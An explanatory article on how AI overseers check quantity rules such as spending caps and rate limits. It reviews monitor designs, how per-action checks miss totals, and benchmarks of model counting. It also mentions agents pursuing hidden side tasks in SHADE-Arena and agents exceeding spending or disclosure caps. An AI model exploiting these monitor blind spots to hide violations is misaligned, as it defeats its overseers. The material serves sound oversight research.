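# How well AI overseers count, add up and track quantities

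## What is an AI overseer doing when it checks a number?

An AI overseer, or monitor, is a language model that reads what another AI system does and reports or blocks rule violations. Companies use AI overseers partly because people are poor overseers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, which suggests that many approve them without reading.

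Some of the rules that overseers check are quantity rules, which an agent breaks only when a count, a sum or a rate passes a stated limit. An overseer might have to total the payments an agent made in a day and compare the total with a spending cap. It might have to count the replies that broke company policy in a week of customer conversations, where the company tolerates up to twenty. Or it might have to check whether an agent called an outside service more than sixty times in any one minute. Each payment, reply or call may be unobjectionable on its own, even when the agent has broken the rule.

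### What the overseer is and what it reads

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or single character, and averages about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it writes an answer, including the answer itself. For the newest Claude models it holds a million tokens, though according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall degrade as it fills.

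Many models now reason step by step, writing out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out, such as "pay supplier B $140". The software then returns a tool result, such as "completed" or "declined". None of these is a counter, so a model without tools has to count as it processes and produces text, which it does reliably only up to a point.

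An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested overseers on trajectories from several research benchmarks, including SHADE-Arena, where some agents pursue a hidden side task. The median SHADE-Arena trajectory was about 28,000 tokens long. A million-token context window holds about 36 trajectories of that length, so an overseer could not read a week of a busy company's conversations at once.

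Overseers do not always see the whole trajectory, and this limits which numbers they can check. The overseer in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes the agent's own prose to keep the agent from persuading the overseer, and removes the tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. An overseer built this way could not add up payments whose amounts appear only in the results. The SHADE-Arena logs, by contrast, keep the results but omit the details that the agent put into each call.

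An overseer may act as a gate, which allows or blocks an action before it takes effect, or it may read the record afterwards. Claude Code's overseer is a gate, and it has been Anthropic's default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions since August 2026. Nagarajan and colleagues study the other case, in which an organisation writes a new rule and wants to know which of its stored trajectories broke it. The arithmetic for a spending cap differs slightly between the two. A gate has to add the pending payment to everything already spent and check whether the result would exceed the cap, while a later reader checks whether the finished total did.

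The gate also has to repeat its check as new messages arrive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes overseers that read each message once, in isolation, from overseers that reread everything so far at each decision. Rereading gives the overseer the history it needs to compute a total, but the amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of messages. If an agent produces a hundred messages of equal length and the overseer decides after each one, it reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages.

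### Four steps from log to verdict

To check any quantity rule, the overseer has to find the relevant events, decide which of them count, add those up, and compare the total with the limit. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about long texts, similarly divides the work into identifying the relevant passages, classifying them and aggregating the results. A quantity rule adds the comparison. Separating the steps is useful because some fail more often than others. In the *Oolong* tests, the models had more trouble with identifying and aggregating than with classifying, but Bertsch and colleagues had deliberately chosen items that are easy to classify.

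Consider an invented log of six events and the rule "the agent's completed payments on 3 March must stay below $500".

| Event | Time on 3 March | What the log records | Correct running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10 | Payment to supplier A, $180, completed | $180 |
| 2 | 09:42 | Price lookup, item listed at $95 | $180 |
| 3 | 11:05 | Payment to supplier B, $140, declined | $180 |
| 4 | 11:06 | Payment to supplier B, $140, completed | $320 |
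| 5 | 15:30 | Payment to supplier C, $120, completed | $440 |
| 6 | 23:58 | Payment to supplier D, $60, completed | $500 |

The total is exactly $500, which is not below $500, so the agent broke the rule. A slip at any of the four steps lets it off:

- *Finding.* The overseer passes over event 5, perhaps because it sits in the middle of a long tool output, and reaches $380.
- *Deciding.* The overseer finds event 6 but assigns it to the next day, and reaches $440.
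- *Accumulating.* The overseer picks the right four payments and adds them up to $490.
- *Comparing.* The overseer reaches $500 and reads "must stay below" as "must not exceed".

If the rule is instead "must not exceed $500", the agent has complied, and the dangerous mistakes are those that push the total above $500. An overseer that includes the price lookup gets $595, and one that includes the declined payment gets $640. Both wrongly accuse the agent of breaking the rule.

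An overseer can also make errors and still reach the correct verdict. Under the original rule, an overseer that wrongly counts the declined payment and overlooks event 5 gets a total of $520 and correctly reports a breach, but on the wrong evidence. A test that scores only verdicts would mark this as correct. Finding which step failed requires the overseer's tally (the number it reports) and preferably the list of events it counted.

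Ordinary scripts can also make errors in finding and deciding. Nagarajan and colleagues used scripts to establish the correct answers for their tests, and an audit found several such errors in them, though the scripts' addition was presumably correct. One script was meant to total charges and refunds above $100 but summed catalogue prices. Another was meant to count the orders an agent had changed, but it included order numbers that had only appeared in a profile lookup. The scripts also paired some tool calls with the wrong results because the logs reused identification numbers. Correcting the pairing raised the number of trajectories that broke the $100 rule from 64 to 79, out of 300.

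### Recorded and judged quantities

Quantity rules differ most in the deciding step. A recorded quantity is one that a program can compute from fields already in the log, such as payment amounts or call times. For a judged quantity, such as the number of rude replies, someone or something must judge each item before counting. Of the three tasks at the start, the spending cap and the call limit concern recorded quantities, while the count of policy violations is usually judged. Rules often involve both kinds. If a company caps an agent's entertainment spending, the amounts are in the log, but someone or something has to decide whether a dinner with a client was entertainment.

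This distinction determines which remedies can work. A program can do all four steps for a recorded quantity, so any trouble the model has with arithmetic no longer matters. It can also do the adding and comparing for a judged quantity, but the result will be no better than the judgements used. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) consider a recount from the original record sound when the quantity is objective. But the recount needs an interpreter when the rule applies a standard written in prose, such as whether an exception in an insurance application is "material". If the interpreter and the system under review are both language models that reason alike, they may make the same misjudgement, and the recount will then confirm the error.

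Better rule languages do not remove the problem. *Sapien* (2026) presents one in which a rule can depend on everything the agent has done and seen so far. For example, a rule can let an agent send money only if the recipient and the amount both appear in the past week's transactions. But these rules still cannot check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

Recorded quantities need interpretation too, but only once, when somebody writes the rule into code, whereas judged quantities need it for every item. Someone must decide whether a declined payment counts, which time zone ends the day, and whether "any one minute" means a minute by the clock or any stretch of sixty seconds. (Forty calls in the last twenty seconds of one minute and forty in the first twenty seconds of the next break a limit of sixty only under the second reading.) Running a second program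 is a weak safeguard against misreading a rule. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), two separately written programs agreed on all twenty rules in all 456 runs of a telecom support agent. Both used the same reading of the rules, so their agreement showed that the code applied that reading correctly, but not whether the reading itself was correct.

The record itself can also be misleading. Kurady and colleagues list dates near the edge of a time window that end up on the wrong side, one insurance loss that appears under two claim numbers, and one customer with several accounts. Even a program that makes no arithmetic errors will get the wrong total from such records every time.

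### Why the distance from the limit matters

Suppose a company tolerates twenty policy violations a week and the overseer's tally is off by one. If the true number is five, the error doesn't matter because a tally of six is still within the limit. If the true number is twenty, a tally of twenty-one leads to a false accusation, and if it is twenty-one, a tally of twenty misses a breach. In general, if the true total is *T* and the agent's limit is *L*, the overseer reports a false breach only when it overcounts by more than *L* − *T*, and misses a real one only when it undercounts by at least *T* − *L*.

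This makes ordinary accuracy scores hard to translate into verdicts. *Oolong* gives a numerical answer 0.75 of a point if it is off by one and 0.56 if it is off by two. Partial credit is sensible for measuring how well a model reads long texts, but when a total is right at a limit, an answer that is off by one in the wrong direction leads the overseer to the wrong verdict. In a few of their tests, Nagarajan and colleagues set the purchase limit one cent above or one cent below the largest total stated in the trajectory, so that only the exact amount gives the right verdict in both versions.

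Two rates describe how often an overseer's verdicts are wrong. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, define them as follows:

- The miss rate is the share of true violations that the overseer fails to flag: FN / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of violations it missed and TP the number it caught.
- The false alarm rate is the share of permitted behaviour that it wrongly flags: FP / (TN + FP), where FP is the number of permitted cases it flagged and TN the number it let pass.

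Yang and colleagues found that false alarms and misses mostly trade off against each other across 22 models, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show the same pattern. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first one flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, which is about nine actions, since the test included only 52 that went beyond what the user had allowed. Neither test was about amounts or counts.

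For quantity rules, the rates can't be interpreted without knowing how far the test cases lie from the limit. An overseer that always counts one too few has a miss rate of zero if every violation in the test exceeds the limit by ten, but 100% if every violation exceeds it by one.

### A model alone, with code, or beside a counter

"Overseer" covers at least three arrangements, which fail at different points. One is a bare model, which reads the log and does all four steps itself, with or without written reasoning.

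A model with access to code can write and run a program, or leave just the adding to one. Bertsch and colleagues describe a simple version, in which a model labels each item separately and a program adds up the labels. A model with access to code may still count without it. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) gives a model a Python environment for answering *Oolong* questions, but instructs it to solve a question by program only if it is completely sure that this will work, and in most cases to print the text and read it.

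In the last arrangement, conventional software keeps the total while a model handles whatever needs judgement. Software can enforce some quantity rules without a model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway whose rules set a spending limit for a group of AI models over a given period. When a user's spending reaches 90% of the limit, the gateway sends a warning email, and at 100% it blocks further use. Claude Code combines a model with a counter. The model decides whether to block each action, and the counter hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, whether or not those blocks were correct.

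## Why can a check on each single action not enforce a limit on the total?

Many controls on agents test one action at a time. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, gives the example of a rule that lets one named user issue refunds of less than $500. An agent acting for that user could issue ten refunds of $499 and pay out $4,990 without breaking the rule. (The written requirement is "$500 or less", so the code also refuses a refund of exactly $500 that the company meant to allow.)

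Kurady and colleagues call this kind of failure a compositional policy violation. Every step passes its check and no component has a bug, but the run as a whole breaks the policy. They argue that a test of one step cannot evaluate a property that the step alone does not determine. Suppose an agent with a daily cap of $250 buys $90 of office supplies. The purchase is fine if the agent has spent nothing else that day, but if it has already spent $180, the purchase brings the total to $270 and breaks the cap. A check that receives only the purchase gets the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A more accurate check would not help, because its input would still leave out the earlier spending.

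Three of the four authors give addresses at RunCtrl, a company in this business. The paper reports no experiment. Its central claim follows from what the check receives, so no experiment is necessary to establish it, but the paper gives no evidence of how often such violations happen. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) made much the same argument six months earlier in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They also had company ties and reported no experiment.

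Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the underlying theory. It describes monitors that carry a state from one step of a program to the next. To enforce the rule "send nothing after reading a file", such a monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. A monitor that remembers nothing would have to block every message or let every message through.

A limit above zero on each purchase can cap total spending only if the number of purchases is also limited. If an agent can make at most ten purchases a day, a limit of $25 each guarantees the $250 cap without a running total of spending. But something still has to count the purchases, and the $25 limit blocks a lone $90 purchase that the cap allows. Schneider warns of this drawback whenever a stricter policy replaces the intended one.

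The spending gateway and the block counter described earlier both keep a running figure, so Kurady and colleagues overstate the case when they describe current governance as almost entirely limited to single steps. Standard Cedar rules depend only on the current request, but AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a newer kind that records the events of a session, so that a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard from Microsoft for checks on running agents, leaves tracking earlier actions to whoever runs the agent. Each policy check "stands on its own", and earlier tool calls affect the verdict only if the surrounding software includes them in the data it passes in, so a company could adopt the standard in full and still have no check on any total.

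### A sum that nobody keeps

The office supplies example is the simplest of three numerical cases that Kurady and colleagues work through. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the $100 limit, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily limit. Kurady and colleagues call this a cumulative sum violation.

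No existing check tests the daily total, so moving or improving the $100 check would not help. The company needs a new check that keeps a running total of the day's spending. When the agent requests the third purchase, the check adds $90 to the $180 already spent, gets $270 and refuses the purchase. It must also match each purchase to the right cap, so it needs a separate total for each agent or team that has its own cap.

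Keeping this state takes little computation. Kaptein and colleagues point out that, for most policies, a checker can update a few values after each step instead of rereading everything the agent has done. Their examples are the number of steps so far, the most sensitive data the agent has touched and whether a person has given approval.

The total can combine different kinds of quantities. A loan applicant's income, requested amount and debt ratio might each pass their own test, even though the combined risk score, which no component computes, is high enough to require referral to a person. The violation can also be unintentional. US law forbids people to split transactions deliberately to avoid reporting requirements, but a purchasing agent can exceed a daily cap just by buying what it was asked to buy.

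### A total that grows after the check

In the next case, the right check exists but runs too early. An insurer requires that any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years go to an underwriting manager before anyone quotes a price. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the check correctly sends the account for an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim from the same five years, which brings the total to $285,000. The insurer still quotes automatically because it doesn't repeat the check. Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering, though nobody in the example is hiding anything.

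Here the existing rule is enough if the insurer updates the loss total as documents arrive and applies the rule again to the final total before committing to the quote.

According to the paper, running the insurer's referral check last works for a single quantity, but there are two objections to this solution. First, a check at the end needs the losses from every earlier document and has to apply a rule that belonged to another step, so it is no longer a check on one step. Second, quantities become final at different times (losses after intake, premiums after rating, exposure after later amendments to the policy), so no single position is late enough for all of them.

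The reply about what the check must know is correct, but accepting it means accepting most of the objection, since the repair proposed in the paper is also a late check. The reply about timing is weaker, because a check immediately before the insurer commits comes after all of those steps and can test every quantity if it has all the totals and rules.

The purchasing case answers the objection better. Each purchase takes effect when the agent makes it, so a check at the end of the day would find the $270 only after the agent had spent it. In the remaining case, the check already runs last and still fails.

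### Exceptions that disappear before the count

The insurer also requires any account with three or more material exceptions (significant departures from its guidelines) to go to someone more senior. Software finds four possible material exceptions in an application, and several later steps then tidy up the file.

| Step | What it does | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Flags an expired certificate, a mismatch between two locations, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in floor area | 4 |
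| Address correction | Treats the two locations as one property | 3 |
| Loss matching | Treats the past loss as a duplicate of a known claim | 2 |
| Materiality review | Treats the floor-area discrepancy as too small to matter | 1 |
| Escalation check | Compares 1 with the threshold of 3 | 1 |

The escalation check never triggers. Any one of the three removals alone would have left three exceptions, enough to send the account to someone senior. It is also hard to attribute the missed escalation to one step, because the count drops below three at whichever removal runs second. Kurady and colleagues call this authority creep, because steps with no authority over escalation have jointly decided it.

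A running total would not help here, because the count of one is a correct count of what remains in the file. The checker has to keep the four original exceptions and the evidence for each, then recount from that evidence using the rule's own definition of a material exception. The paper's general design rule is that a check on a composed quantity should recompute it from the raw record and never rely on the version that earlier steps have processed. This works only if those steps mark what they remove instead of deleting it.

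The example is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The paper counts a judgement call between reasonable readings as authority creep, but not the correction of an error, where there is one right answer. Two of the three removals look like corrections. If the two locations really are one property and the past loss is a duplicate, at most two exceptions were genuine and the account didn't need to go to anyone. The insurer's rule was broken only if at least two of the removals were unjustified. Recounting the exceptions therefore means judging each one again, as with any quantity that depends on judgement.

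Raw evidence also matters when the number is passed on correctly. In a related violation called context collapse, a chain of accurate summaries drops details until the file supports a different decision. In the paper's example, a loss of $180,000 "under investigation" becomes simply a loss of $180,000. An overseer that reads only the last summary could total the losses correctly and not know that one of them was still under investigation.

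### Tests with and without the history

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard that keeps a history with one that doesn't. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B did a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed on its own but the total was limited. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's stated purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure, it never exceeded the limit, and that guard blocked none of 120 control runs in which the agent behaved properly.

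This result is largely expected by design, because the tracking guard tested exactly the rule in question, and Pandey and colleagues interpret it the same way. The practical effect of a missing total also depends on the agent. A second agent, built on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

The same study offers better evidence that a more capable judge doesn't solve the problem, although the rule in this part was not about a quantity. A scheduling assistant could share when its user was free, but the reason a slot was busy was not supposed to influence which free slots it offered. Breaches show up only when someone compares two runs with the same free slots and different reasons. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged such runs one action at a time. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and one blocked an action in three of its 30. When the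 researchers showed the models both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and one flagged it in 17 of 30. Checking most quantity rules requires only the history of one run, unless the limit covers several sessions or agents.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a monitor with and without its accumulated history. The monitor is conventional software that records which files an agent built from which data. In a typical violation, the agent sent an auditor a file made from raw invoice rows when the user had allowed only summary totals. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had its history, but only 16 when it didn't.

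Hossain and colleagues also tested people, who did badly for the same reason. Participants who saw only a short description of the agent's next action approved 66 of 120 forbidden requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log did better, but they still approved 39 of 120, or about a third. Having the necessary information was therefore not enough for them to catch every forbidden request.

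### When the total is out of date

A check that reads the correct total can also approve too much, because the total may change before the payment goes through. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) describe a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each request a one-credit transfer at the same time. Both checks read a total of 9 and approve, so the team ends up spending 11. In a test with 256 competing transfers and a budget with room for 50, systems that only attached the current total to each request let through about 80. Systems that protected the total from the check until the payment went through allowed exactly 50.

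Human approval lengthens the same gap between check and payment from milliseconds to hours. A manager may approve a purchase while the budget has room for it, but other agents may spend that money before the payment goes through. Peng and Wu therefore have the system either check the budget again at payment or reserve the money while the manager decides.

A check on each action can also fail to limit the total when the cost of an action isn't known in advance. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, describes a payment gateway that refuses requests once an agent's wallet is empty. The gateway cannot stop a request already in progress from costing more than the wallet holds.

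### Missing information is different from miscounting

The arithmetic in each of these checks was correct. Ninety is less than 100, 210,000 is less than 250,000, and one is less than three. Even an overseer that never made arithmetic mistakes would have approved all three purchases if it saw only one at a time. An overseer that reads the whole day's log has the information it needs to find the $270 total, but it can still miss a purchase or wrongly add the three up to $240.

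A better model can fix the second kind of failure but not the first. An overseer that reads each message in isolation can't know how much has already been spent, but conventional software could give it that figure, such as "$180 spent today". The overseer would then only have to add $90 and compare the total with the $250 limit.

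## How accurately do language models count and add without tools?

An overseer that has the whole log can still miscount the items in it. How high it can count accurately depends a good deal on whether the items differ from one another and how much other text surrounds them. Almost all the evidence comes from tests of language models in general, so applying it to overseers is an inference.

### Counting identical items

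The simplest test is to count identical items in a row. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a comma-separated row of the letter "a" and asked how many there were. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single integer. Each model first got one item, then two, then three, up to a maximum of 3,000, and only the exact number counted as correct. Many models can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, and Dai and Fan tested those both ways, for a total of 296 measurements.

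The result of each measurement is a counting capacity, the longest sequence that a model counts exactly more often than not. The first wrong answer would be a poor substitute, because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some greater length after its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore fit the whole record. Suppose a model has replied once at each of *n* lengths, and consider a possible boundary after the *k*th. If *c*₁ replies are correct up to the boundary and *c*₂ beyond it, the success rates are *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*), and the log-likelihood of the record is

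ℓ(*k*) = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂).

The capacity is the *k* that maximizes this quantity, provided that *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ is below it. The researchers accept a boundary only if it improves on a single success rate for the whole record by more than ln *n*.

For example, a hypothetical model might count correctly at every length from 1 to 40 except 23, and fail at every length from 41 to 60 except 50. The best cut is at 40, where the success rate drops from 39 in 40 to 1 in 20. Fitting these two rates instead of a single rate improves the log-likelihood by about 29.5, far more than the required ln 60 ≈ 4.1, so the capacity is 40. Using the first wrong answer would put the capacity at 22.

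Of the 296 measurements, 256 ended in a clear run of wrong answers. Nearly all the others stopped because the model reached its 8,192-token output limit, so they give only a lower bound on capacity. Every model with a clear boundary lost count far short of 3,000. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
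| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 |

Newer models don't reliably count further than older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 counted to 158 without reasoning, about a quarter as far as its predecessor. The median count rose from 35 for the four models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. The catalogue includes no models released after August 2026.

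These numbers are in the range of real limits. If a company allows sixty calls a minute and the calls look identical in the log, the median model would lose count before the count reached sixty.

### How the count fails

As the sequence grows, a model's accuracy stays close to perfect up to the boundary and then collapses. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times around their boundaries and found that accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth of the model's capacity. For Claude Fable 5, which has a capacity of 317, this drop occurred between 313 and 345 items.

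The boundary is also fairly stable between runs. For nine of the ten models, repeated estimates had a standard deviation of 6% of capacity or less. Scans that started from short sequences varied more, and a single one can differ from the others by 20 to 30%, so small differences between two models mean little. Because the drop is sudden, an overseer's good results on short logs are almost no evidence that it will do well on longer ones.

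Wrong answers beyond the boundary are often off by a round number. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its boundary in one scan, and in 32 of them its answer was exactly 100 too low. The last digit was usually right. Other answers were round numbers regardless of the true count. If an agent made 400 identical calls when the limit was 350, an overseer that undercounted by 100 would miss the violation, and its tally of 300 would not look suspicious.

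Dai and Fan checked whether models drop the hundred while writing out the answer by asking for the count in English words or as digits separated by spaces. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still exactly 100 short in about half of its errors with words and almost three quarters of its errors with spaced digits. So the model drops the hundred before it writes its final answer, possibly in its reasoning text.

The choice of symbol also affects how far some models can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 370 to 42 with the same change, while three other models hardly changed. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of item and separator, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the choice of symbols for 6%. The remaining 18% came from random variation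 and from symbols affecting some models more than others. Model rankings are therefore fairly reliable, but a capacity measured with one symbol is a poor predictor of how far the same model will count in a log with a different format.

Adding another task may also lower counting capacity. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of links before counting, its capacity fell to about two thirds of normal in all five scans. Most other added tasks made little difference once the researchers accounted for the extra text, so this is weak evidence that an overseer with many rules to check would count worse.

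### Why reasoning doesn't help with identical items

Step-by-step reasoning improves models at most kinds of mathematics, but it did not reliably increase their capacity here. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after confirming that the "off" setting worked. With reasoning on, the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

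The output limit may have held the reasoning models back, since 16 of the 77 ran out of tokens. When the researchers gave those 16 models four times as many tokens, the median change went from zero to one item, but ten still didn't reach a clear boundary. Some used all 32,768 tokens on sequences of 40 to 100 items, which they could have written out in a few hundred tokens.

The letters are hard to count because they are identical and a model cannot mark its input, the way a person with a pencil can cross off each letter. The model can write "40 so far", but that note doesn't show where to continue, because nothing in the text identifies the fortieth "a". In the payment log described earlier, the note "$440 after event 5" does show where to continue, because there is only one event 5.

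The written reasoning fits this explanation. Dai and Fan classified 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In many others, the model wrote out its own numbered list and reported where that list stopped, which was often a round number. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual sequence. Another gave up its tally at 93 and settled on 198, which happened to be correct. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so these texts are imperfect evidence of how the model reached its answer, but they do show that an overseer's written count does not prove that it counted.

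To test the explanation, the researchers gave three reasoning models tasks that are just as long but have distinct steps. In one, the model received a starting value and a list of increases and decreases to apply in order. Two of the models got further on this task than they did when counting identical letters. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at 89 letters, kept the total through 320 changes, the longest list in the test, with almost no errors. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, also got through 320 changes, with 95% accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed at 276 changes, despite a counting capacity of 352.

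Models can also miscount when the items have different neighbours. In another experiment, six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had to count one symbol scattered among others and answer without reasoning first. They gave the exact count only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily when every item was the same. An overseer counting one type of event in a busy log has a similar task, although it could reason first and the log would contain more cues to help it keep track.

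Language models can also make mistakes when copying long sequences. When Dai and Fan told two models to copy the sequence into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied correctly up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond that, Gemini dropped blocks of 50 to 200 items and Claude added extra items. An overseer that retypes a long, repetitive record to pass it to another program may therefore give that program the wrong number of items.

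Dai and Fan hypothesize that counting reflects a broader ability to keep track of long tasks. Among 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the length of tasks a model could complete, even after they controlled for general ability. They haven't shown that a model that counts badly would be a bad agent or overseer.

### Short lists and several counts at once

Models count short lists more accurately. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed models three solved examples, then asked them how many items were in lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. The smallest model in the Qwen3.5 family, with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was right 78% of the time. The 4-billion model reached 96% and the 9-billion model 100%, and larger models also scored at or near 100%. Even a small model can therefore count up to the limit for a rule that allows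 twenty violations, as long as something has already picked out the violations and listed them.

Many of the same models could not reliably identify the item at a given position in a list. With 20 letters, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right letter 84% of the time when counting from the start, but only 16% of the time when counting from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a list of four in 27% of trials. Reasoning helped larger models a lot, raising one Qwen3.6 model from 63% to 94% on such questions. An overseer that has to justify its verdict may correctly report twenty-one violations and then identify the wrong one as the twenty-first.

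An overseer often has several limits to check, and older models did badly when they had to keep several counts at once. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave models a Wikipedia passage and a list of one, three or six words, and asked how often each word occurred. Each model had five attempts at each of 20 passages, and the scores below are the share of passages it got right at least once.

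| Model | One word, short passage | One word, longer passage | Six words, short passage | Six words, longer passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 75% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 90% | 95% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 65% | 45% | 5% |

The longer passages were still only a few paragraphs. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did well on them but fell below 40% when Malek and colleagues used texts more than ten times as long and asked it to count three or more different words. All these models are old, so the percentages are little guide to current ones. The test's design is still useful because it shows that a model that can keep one count may fail when it has to keep six.

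### Counting in long texts

Real logs contain text that the overseer has to interpret before it can count anything. Bertsch and colleagues built the *Oolong* benchmark to test interpreting and counting together. It first appeared in November 2025, and a later revision added newer models.

In the synthetic half of the benchmark, the model reads a long series of short texts, such as text messages, news items or app reviews. Each comes with a date and a user number. The series contains no labels, so the model has to work out for itself which messages are spam or which reviews are positive. The questions then come in three kinds:

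- *Counting questions* concern the whole series, such as how many messages are spam or which label is most common.
- *User questions* restrict the count to certain people, such as which of two users sent more spam.
- *Timeline questions* involve dates, such as whether spam was more common before or after a given day.

To keep the labelling easy, the researchers removed any text that two weaker models had both mislabelled, which was less than 1% of each collection. They asked 400 questions at each length, from about 1,000 tokens upwards. The counts get large, since a 131,000-token series in one collection of short questions contains 3,182 items.

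The other half uses transcripts of a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. A typical question is how many times the players rolled the dice in an episode. The correct answers come from counts that fans had already made by hand. Episodes average 55,000 tokens, and the conversation is messy. In one scene, a player takes back a move and rolls again, and the two rolls should count as one. An overseer counting payments faces the same problem when a payment fails and the agent retries it.

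Numerical answers get the partial credit described earlier, 0.75^|error|, and all other answers are marked right or wrong. A numerical answer that is off by five scores about 0.24, and one that is off by ten scores about 0.06. The size of the total doesn't matter, so answering 531 instead of 521 scores the same as answering 15 instead of 5. An average of 0.75 on numerical questions is a poor guide to verdicts close to a limit, because it could come from a model that is always off by one or from a model that is exactly right three quarters of the time and far off otherwise.

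The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models, at different lengths in tokens.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 | Synthetic, 32,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 48 | 21 |

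Of the 15 models with a score on synthetic texts of 128,000 tokens, all but Gemini 3 Pro were below 50. Timeline questions were consistently the hardest, which suggests that AI overseers may struggle with rules about calls per minute or spending per day.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 already have successors, so current models may well score higher. The one result for a newer model without tools comes from Ehrlich and Blackman (2026). *LCM* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on one of the synthetic collections fell steeply beyond 65,000 tokens and was below 20 on the longest texts, at a million tokens. The researchers work for Voltropy, which makes a competing way of handling long texts, so they had a reason to want a low baseline. But they also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the public test data and answered from memory when it ran inside a coding agent. They removed such answers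 from the agents' scores but couldn't check for them in the model's scores without tools, where any such answers would have raised the scores.

### Labelling is not the main problem

A model could score low because it labels items wrongly or because it adds them up wrongly. To separate the two, Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to each item. This turns a judged quantity into a recorded one, because the model only has to find the relevant items and count them. The scores of the four models in this test rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gain was not consistently larger for longer texts, as it would be if labelling errors accumulated.

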